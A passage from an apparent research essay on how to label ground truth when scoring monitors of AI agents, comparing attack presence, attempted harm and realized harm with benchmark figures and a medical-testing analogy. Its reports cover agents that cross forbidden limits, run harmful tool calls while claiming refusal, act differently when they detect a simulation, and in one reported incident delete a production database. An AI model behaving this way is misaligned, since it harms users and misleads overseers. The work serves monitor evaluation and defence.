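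Chen and colleagues exclude runs in which the agent never reached the planted text, since those runs don't show whether it would have resisted the attack. The exclusion matters most for the weakest agent, MAI-UI-8B, which never reached the text in 53 of the 142 tasks. Attacks succeeded in 40.4% of its remaining runs, a rate that would fall to 25% if the excluded runs counted as safe.

A refusal is harder to classify when the agent also makes the harmful tool call. Agent Security Bench counts an attack as successful if the agent invokes the harmful tool, even if it also refuses. *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) found a refusal in 5% to 28% of these successes, depending on the model and test conditions. The paper therefore also reports a "committed" rate, which leaves out any run where the agent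 refused at some point. With the original tool names, GPT-5-mini's attack success rate was 47.59% under the benchmark's rule and 36.67% under the committed one. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the rates were 22.97% and 20.85%.

Karamchandani and colleagues consider the benchmark's rule useful where calling the tool is itself the security failure, and the committed rate useful for seeing whether the agent goes along with the attack. For attempted harm, the benchmark's rule is the right one, because an assistant that sends the invoices and then writes that it cannot help with such requests has still sent them. Wang and Gao likewise instruct their judges that a defence after the unsafe action may limit the damage but does not undo the attempt.

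Models refuse in text but still take the harmful action often enough to matter. *Mind the GAP* (2026) reports that when GPT-5.2 refused in text under instructions that encouraged tool use, it still carried out the forbidden action 79.3% of the time. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) describes openly available models that declined a request in words after they had already issued the tool call. Refusals in ordinary chat don't reliably predict what a model will do with tools either. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) compared how five models responded in chat and with tools, and in some cases a model carried out as many as 66% of the requests it had refused in chat. An evaluator who labels runs by searching for refusals would therefore mark many harmful runs as safe.

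### Plans, mistakes and intent

A dangerous plan that the agent never acts on is not attempted harm. Caldwell and colleagues exclude private reasoning, as well as text in which the agent considers crossing a limit but doesn't cross it.

Experiments by Jia and colleagues give a practical reason for this. The researchers replayed AgentDojo runs up to the point where the agent read the injection, then let it continue several times from the same state. When Qwen3-8B wrote out its reasoning before acting, the continuations often ended differently. They also restarted the model from partway through its reasoning. In the banking tasks, the first 30% of the reasoning accounted for 36% of the variation in outcome that remained when the model read the injection, and the first 70% accounted for 62%. A plan partway through the reasoning is therefore an unreliable guide to what the agent will do. A team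 that wants early warnings may still use alarms on such plans, but it should score those alarms against a separate label.

The same experiments show that the task alone doesn't determine whether a model attempts harm. With reasoning switched on, two runs of the same task differed on this in up to 35% of cases. Evaluators need to label the run that the monitor read, because a label from an earlier run of the same task could easily be wrong.

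"Attempted harm", as used here, doesn't require intent, although the word "attempt" suggests it and criminal law usually requires it for an attempted crime. Nobody can observe an agent's intentions directly, and a payroll file sent to the whole company does the same damage whether the agent misread the request or followed an attacker's instructions.

The purpose behind an action can differ from its effect. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan had a model propose actions from a given screen, sometimes asking for ordinary tasks and sometimes for subtly unsafe ones. Annotators then judged the actions without relying on what the model was trying to do. They labelled 88 of the 105 deliberately unsafe proposals unsafe and the other 17 merely unrelated. They also labelled 19 of the 112 ordinary proposals unsafe. Labels based on purpose would therefore have been wrong for 36 of the 217 actions.

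Mistakes are also common when nobody is attacking. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan changed the surroundings of ordinary desktop tasks so that a careless shortcut would do damage. In one, the user asks the agent to clear the YouTube entries from a browser history that also contains entries that should stay. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete the original versions, but in 17 of the 45 altered ones it finished the job and broke at least one safety condition, for instance by deleting too much.

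Because this label ignores intent, a run in which an agent means to do harm but issues a harmless call by mistake counts as negative. Researchers looking for agents that deliberately work against their users would want to study that run closely. They need a second label for evidence of intent, since requiring intent for this one would exclude harmful calls made by accident.

### Where an attempt begins

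For a monitor that can stop a run, the start time of an attempt matters as well as whether there was one. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) defines a "harm window" that opens when the agent first commits to anything harmful and closes when it carries out the overall goal. A monitor gets credit only if its first alarm falls inside the window.

In the main example, a user leads an agent through a password theft in small steps. The agent drafts a phishing email at message 14 and, at message 25, commits to sending it. It collects the passwords that come back and logs in. At message 67 it commits to mailing the stolen data to the attacker, and the call at message 68 sends it. The window runs from message 25 to message 68, so an alarm at message 1 would be too early and one at message 71 too late.

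The window starts slightly before an attempt as defined here, because the agent can announce a harmful step before it issues the call. The attempt begins with the call that sends the phishing email. The draft at message 14 is preparation, because the agent still has to act again before anyone receives it. Message 68 would be too late, because by then the agent has tricked people out of their passwords and used them.

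To test whether monitors respond to harmful actions or only to harmful talk, Pramod and colleagues made 1,644 "refusal twins". Each twin copies a harmful run up to a certain point and then has the agent refuse. If the refusal comes exactly where the first harmful commitment would have been, the agent has done nothing harmful and any alarm is false. Monitors instructed to judge the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these twins on most models, at thresholds meant to keep false alarms on ordinary harmless runs to 10%.

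Labelling where the harm in a run began is harder than labelling the run as a whole. Pramod and colleagues had language models mark the starting point, and when two different models labelled the same 40 runs, they chose the same message in 67.5% of them. Scores that depend on the exact step are therefore less reliable than scores for whole runs.

Wang and Gao's instructions divide the path to harm into four stages, which can help with such decisions. An agent may be exposed to an attack, adopt its aim, attempt the harmful action or realize the harm. Wang and Gao compared five LLM judges on 5,219 runs, about four fifths of which came from two existing datasets, TraceSafe and MCPHunt. They revised the labels in these datasets so that runs in which the agent resisted an injection no longer counted as unsafe. Anyone who reuses published labels should check for the same problem, because "unsafe"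 may mean only that the agent was exposed to an attack.

### Violations with and without success

ScopeBench shows how many attempts an evaluator would miss by counting only successful ones. In each of its 30 tasks, the agent must recover a secret string, which security testers call a flag, from a web application. Caldwell and colleagues put the flag where the agent can reach it only by breaking a limit the client has set. In the helpdesk task, for example, the flag is in a restricted ticket, which the agent can read only by reassigning it. An agent that obeys the rules cannot complete any of the tasks, so a submitted flag proves a violation.

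An agent that submits no flag may have stayed within the limits, or it may have crossed them and still failed. To tell these cases apart, Caldwell and colleagues gave every run without a submitted flag to an LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 5. The judge could search the whole run and had a list of the forbidden operations. It didn't know which model had produced the run, and to report a violation it had to cite a specific call and the rule that the call broke.

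They ran eight models on the 30 tasks, using two wordings of the limits and three attempts per wording. This gave 180 runs per model and 1,440 in all:

| Model | All violations | Flag submitted | Flag recovered but withheld | Limit crossed, flag never recovered | No violation found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 118 | 58 | 9 | 51 | 62 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 103 | 42 | 11 | 50 | 77 |
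| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81 | 34 | 13 | 34 | 99 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 71 | 36 | 0 | 35 | 109 |
| GLM-5.2 | 63 | 24 | 2 | 37 | 117 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54 | 17 | 6 | 31 | 126 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B | 44 | 8 | 5 | 31 | 136 |
| Trinity-Large-Thinking | 24 | 8 | 0 | 16 | 156 |
| **Total** | **558** | **227** | **46** | **285** | **882** |

Checking for completion alone would find 227 of the 558 violations (41%), those in which the agent submitted the flag. Searching the tool outputs for the flag would add the 46 runs where the agent recovered it but did not submit it, raising the share to 49%. Caldwell and colleagues repeatedly saw the agent cross the limit, recover the flag, recognize that it had gone out of bounds and look for a permitted route until it ran out of turns. This is better behaviour than submitting the flag, but the agent had already read what it was forbidden to read.

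The remaining 285 violations left no flag to search for, because the agent contacted a forbidden machine, account or function but the call failed or didn't produce the flag. The judge's verdict is the only evidence for these violations, and a blinded audit found that it sometimes reports a violation in runs that stayed within the limits. The true share of violations found by completion is therefore probably somewhat above 41%.

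Counting completions can also hide differences between models. Trinity and Nemotron each submitted the flag in 8 of 180 runs and solved 12.2% of the tasks when there were no limits, so by completion they look equally safe and capable. But when all violations are included, Trinity crossed the limits in 24 runs and Nemotron in 44.

These rates are higher than one would expect in ordinary work, because the agent could not reach its goal by permitted means. A ScopeBench violation is also not quite the same as attempted harm. Crossing a client's limit is a breach of contract and may be a crime, but some of the forbidden calls might have done little damage if they had succeeded.

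### Skill, luck and the case for the label

A monitor's alarm about an attempted attack is no less correct if the attempt fails because the agent is clumsy or another safeguard catches it. In *RedTeamCUA*, Liao, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested agents that operate a computer on 864 injection cases, measuring completed attacks with code and attempted ones with an LLM judge. Every agent attempted more attacks than it completed, and attempt rates reached 92.5%. Liao and colleagues conclude that the agents often failed because they lacked skill rather than because they resisted, so a more capable agent with the same weakness could do more damage.

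In *Mind the GAP*, researchers added rules that stopped forbidden data from reaching the user, which cut leaks by 6 to 31 percentage points across six models. They detected no change in how often the models tried the forbidden calls, though they could have missed changes smaller than about 10 to 13 points. If evaluators counted only leaks as positives, adding such rules would make a monitor appear to raise more false alarms even if its alarms stayed the same. Labels for attempted harm would stay about the same, so the score would reflect the monitor rather than the other defences around it.

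### Objections

To label a failed action, evaluators must judge what would have happened if it had worked, and they can get this wrong. By definition, the label depends on what the action would do if it took effect, however unlikely that was, so an agent's attempt to break into a server through a flaw gets the same label even if the owner fixed the flaw last month. Evaluators can replace much of the guesswork with rules they write in advance, as Caldwell and colleagues did with forbidden operations and Jia and colleagues did with attacker identifiers. But if an agent makes a private folder readable by the whole company, the harm depends on who would have looked inside, and a written rule can only settle such cases by convention.

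Experts also disagree about which runs contain a violation. Five people labelled 100 ScopeBench runs for Caldwell and colleagues and were unanimous on only 68. Their Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.64. They were unanimous on 88.1% of individual calls, but most calls in a run are probably easy to judge.

Disagreement over labels is a weakness of this standard compared with a list of planted attacks, but evaluators can make it visible. *AgentAuditor* (Luo, Dai et al., 2025) marks ambiguous runs in its test set and provides labels under both a strict and a lenient standard. If a monitor scores about the same under both, the disputed cases hardly affect the result. If the scores differ, reporting only one would hide how much it depends on the choice of standard. Where people disagree because the rules are vague, clarifying the rules would be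 better than taking a majority vote.

Finally, a yes-or-no label gives trivial attempts the same weight as grave ones. Caldwell and colleagues acknowledge that their label ignores how many violations a run contains, how serious they are and whether they are reversible. Out of 100 attempts, a monitor could catch the 95 minor ones, miss the five that would have wiped a database, and still have a sensitivity of 95%.

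The remedy is to record severity separately and report sensitivity at each level. Wang and Gao's judges rate severity from 0 to 5 alongside their verdict on whether the run was safe. Their overall risk score is less suitable because its top level covers "severe, deliberate, repeated, or realized harm", which mixes how bad an action was with whether it succeeded. A drawback of separate reporting is that grave attempts are likely to be rare in any test set, so the sensitivity that matters most will often be the least certain. With only five such runs, one extra miss lowers the measured sensitivity by 20 percentage points.

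## Realized harm as the ground truth

Evaluators who label realized harm check whether damage occurred, so they don't have to judge what a failed action would have done. In the invented set of 1,000 email runs, 40 are positive under this standard.

### How evaluators establish harm

One method is to compare the environment before and after the run. Many benchmarks automate a narrow version of this with code that checks for one expected fact, such as whether money reached the attacker's account. Jiao and Anderson tested monitors against such labels, which classified 369 of 2,075 AgentDojo runs as unsafe. *NRT-Bench* (2026), a test of AI operators in a simulated control room, takes its main measure of attack success from the simulator's state and uses separate annotations to inspect near misses.

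A narrow check can miss harm that happens in an unexpected way. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, 2026) gives the example of a check that watches one location for a stolen file and finds nothing when the agent saves the file under another name. A full comparison of the environment before and after the agent's work would show the new file. Someone would still have to decide which differences are harmful, because the agent's legitimate work also changes the environment.

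Evaluators can also read the records that services keep. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) logged every database write in 2,160 simulated airline and retail runs, then used a simple rule to compare whether a write was expected with whether one occurred. The agent made a forbidden write in 11 runs. The rule caught all 11, an LLM judge caught at most one, and a stronger judge caught five. Service records also preserve evidence of harm that the agent later covers up. If the assistant forwards the invoices and then deletes the message from the sent folder, the mailbox may look unchanged, but the mail server's log will show the transfer.

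Tool messages to the agent are a poor substitute for these records. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) describes a tool in MedAgentBench, a test of medical agents, that reports a successful write without changing any record. An evaluator who trusted that message could label a run as harmful even though the patient's file was unchanged.

In real deployments, often nobody has saved the starting state or planned a check, so people have to investigate the incident afterwards using logs, backups and reports from those affected. An investigation can uncover kinds of harm that nobody thought to test for, but it begins only once somebody notices the damage.

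### The outcome-based rule

*The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) counts an agent's action as unsafe "only if it produces a concrete harmful outcome". Its benchmark, OS-Blind, has 300 desktop tasks in which the user's instruction is harmless and the danger comes from the environment or from the effects of carrying out the instruction. Under the paper's definition, an agent that opens a phishing website but leaves without entering any personal information has acted safely.

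The main argument for this rule is that people want a monitor to prevent harm. A company that installs one to stop leaks wants to know how many leaks it catches, and a count of suspicious emails or failed transfers measures that only indirectly. The rule also covers accidents. In one kind of OS-Blind task, the agent forwards a document to an outside recipient, as asked, without noticing that it contains confidential passwords. Claude 4.5 Sonnet caused one of the listed harms in at least one of three runs on 73% of the tasks, although no user had asked for anything harmful.

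Ding and colleagues add that observable outcomes leave less room for disagreement. For 250 of the tasks, experts wrote down which behaviour would count as a successful attack, and an LLM judge applied those descriptions. Its verdicts agreed closely with those of human experts, with a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.945 for one agent and 0.864 for another (1 is perfect agreement). The written descriptions probably explain part of this agreement, since they settled many questions before anyone looked at a run.

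The other 50 tasks show how easily evaluators drift away from the rule. They use deceptive pop-ups, and Ding and colleagues count an attack as successful if the agent clicks the option that indicates trust. A click is closer to attempted harm, because the user may not have been harmed yet. Even in the phishing tasks, a password typed into the researchers' replica of a phishing site doesn't reach a thief, so "realized harm" in a test environment means a state that the researchers have agreed to treat as damage.

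### What the evidence source changes

Evaluators who agree on this definition can still assign different labels if they look for the harm in different places. *REDAgentBench* (Vaughan, 2026), a commentary on the benchmark of that name, reports results from 1,661 attack cases covering email, banking, web browsing and other services. When evaluators judged harm from the transcript alone, the measured attack success rate was 7.7 to 11.7 percentage points lower than when they checked the state of the environment. At least that share of the labels must have differed between the two methods, and possibly more, because differences in opposite directions cancel out in the total.

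Setia and colleagues studied the two sources of evidence separately. One LLM judge read the transcript. Another used the same model and the same list of harms but never saw the transcript, and instead explored the environment with read-only tools. They compared the judges on two sets of tasks from a benchmark called DecodingTrust, where they confirmed the harm by inspecting the environment independently, and on OS-Harm, where people had labelled the runs from transcripts. The table covers the harms on which both judges gave a verdict:

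| Test set | Harms | Found by both | By the state judge only | By the transcript judge only | By neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DecodingTrust, file system | 44 | 28 | 11 | 2 | 3 |
| DecodingTrust, browser | 22 | 5 | 16 | 0 | 1 |
| OS-Harm | 61 | 33 | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| **Total** | **127** | **66** | **33** | **10** | **18** |

The transcript judge found 60% of the harms and the state judge found 78%. Counting a run as harmful if either judge flagged it raised the share to 86%. The browser results somewhat overstate the state judge's performance, because the comparison leaves out the 26 of 75 browser runs on which it gave no verdict. The state judge also raised more false alarms, flagging 14 of 86 harmless OS-Harm runs, while the transcript judge flagged 6.

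Eight of the ten harms that only the transcript judge found were OS-Harm runs in which the agent complied with a harmful instruction but did not change the environment. Those runs contain no realized harm in the sense used here, so the state judge was arguably right about them. Excluding them raises the state judge's share from 78% to 83%. Its other failures are more serious. In one run the agent deleted documents, and the transcript recorded the deletion command. The state judge had no copy of the starting state, so it couldn't tell a deleted file from one that had never existed.

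Setia and colleagues found that a judge investigated less when it had the transcript as well as access to the environment. On the 150 OS-Harm runs, it averaged 12.6 tool calls per run with both sources and 24.1 with only the environment. Judging the two sources separately revealed more harms than judging them together on all three sets, but on two of them the difference was only one or two runs, so the evidence for reduced effort is stronger than the evidence for lower accuracy. They suggest using the expensive state judge once to discover harms that a benchmark's checks miss, then writing cheap checks for those harms.

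### Public incident records

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 public records of events involving AI agents and related systems, disclosed between 2022 and 2026. It records harm as realized only if a real party suffered a consequence. One example is a July 2025 incident in which a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live production database after repeated instructions to make no changes. In June 2025, researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data, but the registry lists this as a demonstration because nobody documented harm to a customer.

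| How the event came to light | Records | With realized harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Safety failure with no adversary | 92 | 87 |
| Vulnerability that researchers disclosed responsibly | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

A label for attack presence would miss all 92 safety failures, which include destructive commands and posts that nobody asked the agent to publish. By contrast, Kumar and colleagues found that an attacker triggers the failure in all 1,054 tests in InjecAgent, a widely used prompt-injection test set.

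The share of agent accidents that do damage is probably lower than the registry's 87 in 92, because people report accidents when something went wrong. An agent that tries to delete a database but lacks permission gives people little reason to write about it. Suppose agents make 100 dangerous errors and half of them cause harm. If people publish 20 of the 50 harmful errors and one of the 50 harmless ones, the public record will show harm in 20 of 21 cases, or 95%, which is about the share among the registry's accidents. Kumar and colleagues make the same point about safeguards, noting that "controls that hold are seldom reported". Across the whole registry, 38% of entries involve realized harm, mainly because researchers publish many vulnerabilities that nobody is known to have exploited.

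Evaluators can use these records to decide what to test, but they can't score a monitor on them alone. The registry contains no sample of ordinary harmless runs, which evaluators need to estimate specificity. It also includes only harms that existing safeguards failed to stop, so a monitor's sensitivity on them may differ from its sensitivity on all the harms agents attempt.

### Luck and permissions

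The usual objection to scoring monitors on harm is that whether an attempt does damage depends partly on luck and other safeguards. Much also depends on the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and enforces its permissions. *HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tested the same attacks on the same model, GLM-5.2, in three harnesses. Attacks succeeded in 54.7% of runs with OpenClaw, 23.8% with Hermes and 12.6% with Nanobot. Permissions may explain only part of this gap, because a harness also affects what the model sees and so how it behaves. But an evaluator who scored one monitor on all three would have over four times as many positive runs with OpenClaw as with Nanobot.

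This dependence is acceptable for someone who runs a particular system. A company whose mail server blocks most outside transfers has fewer leaks to catch and may reasonably decide that a monitor isn't worth the cost. But that result may not hold after the company relaxes the server's rules, or for another company with different permissions.

A good result can also follow dangerous steps. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, replayed real hospital admissions to AI systems day by day, showing only the evidence available at each point. The systems recommended tests and treatments along the way and then gave a final diagnosis. Clinicians rated the potential harm of each decision. Among runs on records from a Chinese teaching hospital that ended in an acceptable diagnosis, 55.2% included at least one decision with moderate or severe potential harm (95% confidence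 interval 42.9% to 66.9%). The figure was 76.2% on admissions from a US hospital and 39.6% on a public set of shorter cases. The most common failure was leaving out an urgent action.

The study shows that evaluators can't infer safe conduct from a good outcome. It doesn't show how often luck prevents an injury, because no patient received this advice. An acceptable diagnosis also measures only success at the task, since a correctly diagnosed patient can still come to harm. Office tasks show a milder version of the same problem. EconoTimes' *ShellBench Finds AI Agents Passed Tasks While Breaking Safety Rules* (2026) reports safety failures in 2,589 of 26,151 simulated runs that otherwise met the requirements for correctness, or about 10%.

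The clinical study also provides the best argument for using realized harm, even though luck affects outcomes. In a pilot, ten annotators with clinical backgrounds rated the same 50 errors, and their agreement on whether an error carried moderate or severe potential harm was little better than chance (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.16). Labels based on what might have happened can therefore depend heavily on who assigns them.

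### Harm after the run ends

An agent can take an action that causes harm only later, such as scheduling a payment. In one of Setia and colleagues' tests, the agent installed software to record keystrokes, but the state judge found no harm because the software had not yet taken effect at the time of the check.

Casheekar and Tangirala (2026), in *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?*, isolated the problem by replaying fixed tool calls that asked a service to change a value. The service acknowledged each request at once but made the change after 0, 25, 100 or 250 milliseconds. In all 150 trials with a delay, the label at the end of the run differed from the label after the change went through. The experiment shows that a delay of only 25 milliseconds can make the two labels differ, but not how often real benchmarks mislabel such cases, because they chose the delays.

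Casheekar and Tangirala recommend deciding in advance what period the label covers. "Visible when the run ends" and "completed within 24 hours" are different outcomes, and evaluators can measure either. If an operation is still pending, they can wait for it to finish, cancel it and confirm the cancellation, or report the run as unresolved. When evaluating a monitor, waiting is better if the environment makes it safe, because cancelling a harmful operation prevents the harm that the label is meant to record. They also warn that leftover changes can affect the next run, so evaluators need to reset the environment once pending operations have finished. Otherwise, they may blame one run for damage caused by an earlier one.

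Some harm won't appear within any practical waiting period. Bai and colleagues therefore record separately whether an attacker's influence remains in the agent's memory, settings or installed extensions after the run. With GLM-5.2 in Nanobot, influence remained in 18.8% of runs, while attacks succeeded in 12.6%. So in at least 6% of runs, influence remained even though the attack failed. A team that labels only completed harm would count those runs as negative and could miss the cause of a later incident.

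### When the monitor prevents the harm

The most awkward objection applies to monitors that work. Suppose a monitor for the email assistant flags 36 of the 40 runs with realized harm, and also flags 48 of the 960 others. If it only watches, evaluators can calculate its accuracy in the usual way. If it blocks every run it flags, and does so in time, 36 of the harms never happen:

| | Monitor only watches | Monitor blocks flagged runs |
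|---|---|---|
| Harm occurred, flagged | 36 | 0 |
| Harm occurred, not flagged | 4 | 4 |
| No harm, flagged | 48 | 84 |
| No harm, not flagged | 912 | 912 |
| **Sensitivity** | **90%** | **0%** |
| **Specificity** | **95%** | **92%** |
| **Positive predictive value** | **43%** | **0%** |

The four remaining harms are all misses, so the monitor's apparent sensitivity is 0%, and its 36 correct alarms look like false alarms. Medical researchers call this the treatment paradox. A test identifies patients at high risk, doctors treat them successfully, and the test seems wrong because the illnesses it predicted never occurred.

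A much worse monitor that caught only 4 of the 40 harms would also score 0%, because the other 36 would all be misses. The figure therefore can't be used to tell a good monitor from a bad one. It can even rise when intervention is slower. If half of the better monitor's 36 blocks came too late, 22 harms would occur, the monitor would have flagged 18 of them, and its apparent sensitivity would be 82%.

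Evaluators can build this problem into their labels without noticing. *HARDE* (2026) instructs an LLM judge to count an attack as unsuccessful if a safeguard blocks the malicious action and the agent doesn't complete it. That is a sensible way to measure how much protection the safeguard provides, but it would be a poor way to measure how well it detects attacks. The judge also gives a separate safety verdict, which counts an attempt as unsafe even if it was blocked. This works only if the monitor steps in after the agent has issued the harmful call, because stopping the run earlier prevents the attempt as well.

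### Finding out what would have happened

The simplest remedy is a silent trial, in which the monitor records its alarms but nobody sees them. The harms then occur as they would have without the monitor, and evaluators can count how many it flagged. If the company already runs the assistant without a monitor, a silent trial adds no danger. But it means ignoring warnings that could have prevented damage, so the company may want someone to review the most serious alarms and intervene. Evaluators then can't learn how those runs would have ended without the intervention. They can avoid this tradeoff by running the monitor on stored runs whose outcomes they already know, although those runs may come from older agents that behaved differently.

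Simulated execution lets the harmful action go ahead where it can't hurt anyone. Bai and colleagues used mock services for payments, messages and other external actions, and recreated the environment before every run. In a live system, evaluators could copy the environment when the monitor raises an alarm, block the real run, and let the agent continue in the copy. Chen and colleagues did something similar with their hospital records, freezing each run at its first serious error and continuing it in four ways, one without correction. Because agents can act differently each time, evaluators would need several continuations of each run to estimate how likely the harm was.

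A simulation can only return what its builders provided for. When the AI systems in Chen and colleagues' study requested a test that the hospital had never performed, they got no result. Agents may also notice that they are in a simulation. Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026), two government institutes that jointly tested agents for data leaks, reported "simulation-aware behavior". An agent that recognizes the simulation might behave better there than it would have in the real system, and the evaluators would then mistake a monitor's correct alarm for a false one.

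The third remedy is to withhold the intervention at random. In the example, the monitor raises 84 alarms. If the company ignores a random quarter of them, about 21 flagged runs will proceed and about 9 will cause harm. Multiplying by four gives an estimate of 36 harms among all the flagged runs if none were stopped. Adding the four that the monitor missed gives 40, which recovers the sensitivity of 36/40, or 90%. Unlike a silent trial, this method can continue after the monitor goes into service, so it can detect changes in accuracy over time.

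To run the experiment, the company chooses to allow nine harms it was warned about, and the people harmed may never have agreed to take part. Medical researchers usually justify withholding a treatment at random on the grounds that they don't know whether it does more good than harm. The same can be true of blocking a run after a milder alarm. More than half of the alarms in the example would interrupt harmless work, so blocking might do more harm than good if the damage it prevents is small and easy to undo. But there is no such uncertainty when the alarm is about wiping a database or publishing patients' records. The company should always block those runs, and evaluators should score those alarms using simulation or labels for attempted harm.

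## How the choice changes which monitor looks better

Evaluators often score monitors to choose between them, and changing the target condition can change which one scores best, even when the monitors stay the same.

Take two monitors for the email assistant. Monitor A is good at spotting attacks. It flags 90% of runs with an attack and 10% of the rest. Monitor B is good at spotting harmful actions, and flags 90% of runs with attempted harm and 10% of the rest. Assume that these rates hold evenly within each group. On the 1,000 invented runs, the monitors would raise these alarms:

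| What happened | Runs | Flagged by A | Flagged by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack, resisted | 120 | 108 | 12 |
| Attack, harmful action without effect | 50 | 45 | 45 |
| Attack, harm occurred | 30 | 27 | 27 |
| No attack, clean run | 780 | 78 | 78 |
| No attack, agent's own error, without effect | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| No attack, agent's own error, harm occurred | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **260** | **180** |

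To score A on attempted harm, add its alarms on the four kinds of run that contain a harmful action: 45 + 27 + 1 + 1 = 74 of 100, a sensitivity of 74%. Its other 186 alarms fall on the 900 runs without a harmful action and leave 714 of them unflagged, a specificity of 79%. The same method gives the remaining scores:

| Target condition | A: sensitivity | A: specificity | B: sensitivity | B: specificity |
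|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack presence | 180/200 = 90% | 720/800 = 90% | 84/200 = 42% | 704/800 = 88% |
| Attempted harm | 74/100 = 74% | 714/900 = 79% | 90/100 = 90% | 810/900 = 90% |
| Realized harm | 28/40 = 70% | 728/960 = 76% | 36/40 = 90% | 816/960 = 85% |

Monitor A scores better on both measures if the target is attack presence, and Monitor B scores better on both if the target is attempted or realized harm. The two monitors differ only on resisted attacks and the agent's own errors, which make up 140 of the 1,000 runs.

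The gap also depends on the agent. Suppose a newer version of the assistant resists all but 8 of the 200 attacks and makes the same 20 errors on its own. Monitor A still catches 90% of attacks, but its expected sensitivity to attempted harm falls from 74% to about 33%, because 20 of the 28 remaining attempts involve no attacker.

B could also lose its lead on realized harm to a third monitor that predicted which messages the mail server would block and didn't flag those attempts. If this monitor flagged 90% of runs with realized harm and 10% of the rest, it would beat B on realized harm, with a specificity of 90% against B's 85%. Its sensitivity to attempted harm would be only 42%.

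### The medical rule

*Target practice* (Lord, Staub and colleagues, 2011) argues that the decision a test will guide should determine its target condition. One example is a CT scan for polyps, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Doctors use the scan to decide whether to send a patient for a colonoscopy, and the risk from tiny polyps is low enough that they use a size threshold of 10 mm or, at the lowest, 6 mm. The scan's sensitivity is 93% for polyps of at least 10 mm, 86% for those of at least 6 mm, and as low as 45% if polyps of every size count. Someone who saw only the last figure might reject the scan even though it is good at detecting the polyps that matter for the decision.

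Different decisions about the same disease can require different targets. Doctors commonly treat a neck artery as clinically important once it has narrowed by half, because the risk of stroke is higher beyond that point. But trials show a clear benefit from surgery only when the narrowing is 70% to 99%, so a test used to select patients for surgery needs the stricter target.

In prostate screening, the target can even affect which of two tests looks better. Some prostate cancers are unlikely ever to threaten the patient's life, and finding them can lead to needless treatment. In a Swedish trial led by Eklund (2021), researchers randomly assigned men with a raised level of PSA (prostate-specific antigen, a protein in the blood) to one of two procedures. One group was due to have a standard biopsy, which samples the prostate at 10 to 12 points. The other was due to have an MRI scan, followed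 by a biopsy mainly if the scan looked suspicious. The men's cancers break down as follows:

| Target condition | Standard biopsy (603 men) | MRI first (929 men) |
|---|---|---|
| Any cancer | 179 (30%) | 233 (25%) |
| Clinically significant cancer | 106 (18%) | 192 (21%) |
| Clinically insignificant cancer | 73 (12%) | 41 (4%) |

Standard biopsy looks better if the aim is to find any cancer, and MRI if the aim is to find significant cancer. The trial showed that MRI was not meaningfully worse at finding significant cancer, but it did not establish that MRI was better, because the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 1 percentage point worse to 7 points better.

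A larger review, *Prostate Magnetic Resonance Imaging, with or Without Magnetic Resonance Imaging-targeted Biopsy* (Drost, Osses and colleagues, 2019), supports the same pattern. It pooled 20 studies of men who had never had a biopsy. The MRI procedure found about 5% more significant cancers than standard biopsy, a difference that could be chance, and 37% fewer insignificant ones. However, taking biopsies only from suspicious areas on the scan may miss some significant cancers. In *Results after Four Years of Screening for Prostate Cancer* (2024), this approach cut diagnoses of insignificant cancer by 57% but also found 16% fewer significant cancers, with a confidence interval from 34% fewer to 7% more.

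Death from prostate cancer is a third possible target, and the natural one for deciding whether a country should offer screening. *European Study of Prostate Cancer Screening* (Roobol, de Vos and colleagues, 2025) followed 162,236 men for a median of 23 years. Inviting men for PSA tests reduced deaths from the disease by 13% and increased diagnoses by 30%. It prevented one death per 456 men invited, compared with one per 628 at 16 years. A doctor deciding whether to take a biopsy this week can't wait that long to learn which cancers were dangerous, so significant cancer is the more practical target for that decision.

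The PSA test's AUC also varies with the target. *Re-evaluating the diagnostic efficacy of PSA as a referral test* reports an AUC of 0.61 for any cancer and 0.68 for significant cancer in the same 2,767 men. In *Prostate specific antigen concentration at age 60 and death or metastasis*, Vickers, Cronin and colleagues found an AUC of 0.90 for death from prostate cancer by age 85. Part of that increase probably comes from the different population. Vickers and colleagues tested men from the general public, whereas doctors had already referred the men in the other study, and referral makes the sick and the healthy harder to tell apart.

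### What the alarm sets off

The right target for a safety monitor depends on what happens when the alarm goes off. If the alarm quarantines content before the agent reads it, the target should be attack presence. Monitor A would remove hostile text from 180 of the 200 attacked runs and disturb 80 runs that were not attacked. Monitor B would be a poor choice because it would miss 116 attacked runs. It may also raise the alarm only after the agent starts to misbehave, which is too late for a quarantine.

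If a monitor's alarm blocks an action, the monitor should be tested on whether it detects attempted harm. *ScopeJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) tested language models as gatekeepers for agents that do security testing. The gatekeeper accepts or rejects each proposed tool call before it runs, so professional testers labelled the individual calls. A gatekeeper given only a general policy and the proposed call caught almost no violations, because the user's request, which it wasn't shown, defines what is out of bounds.

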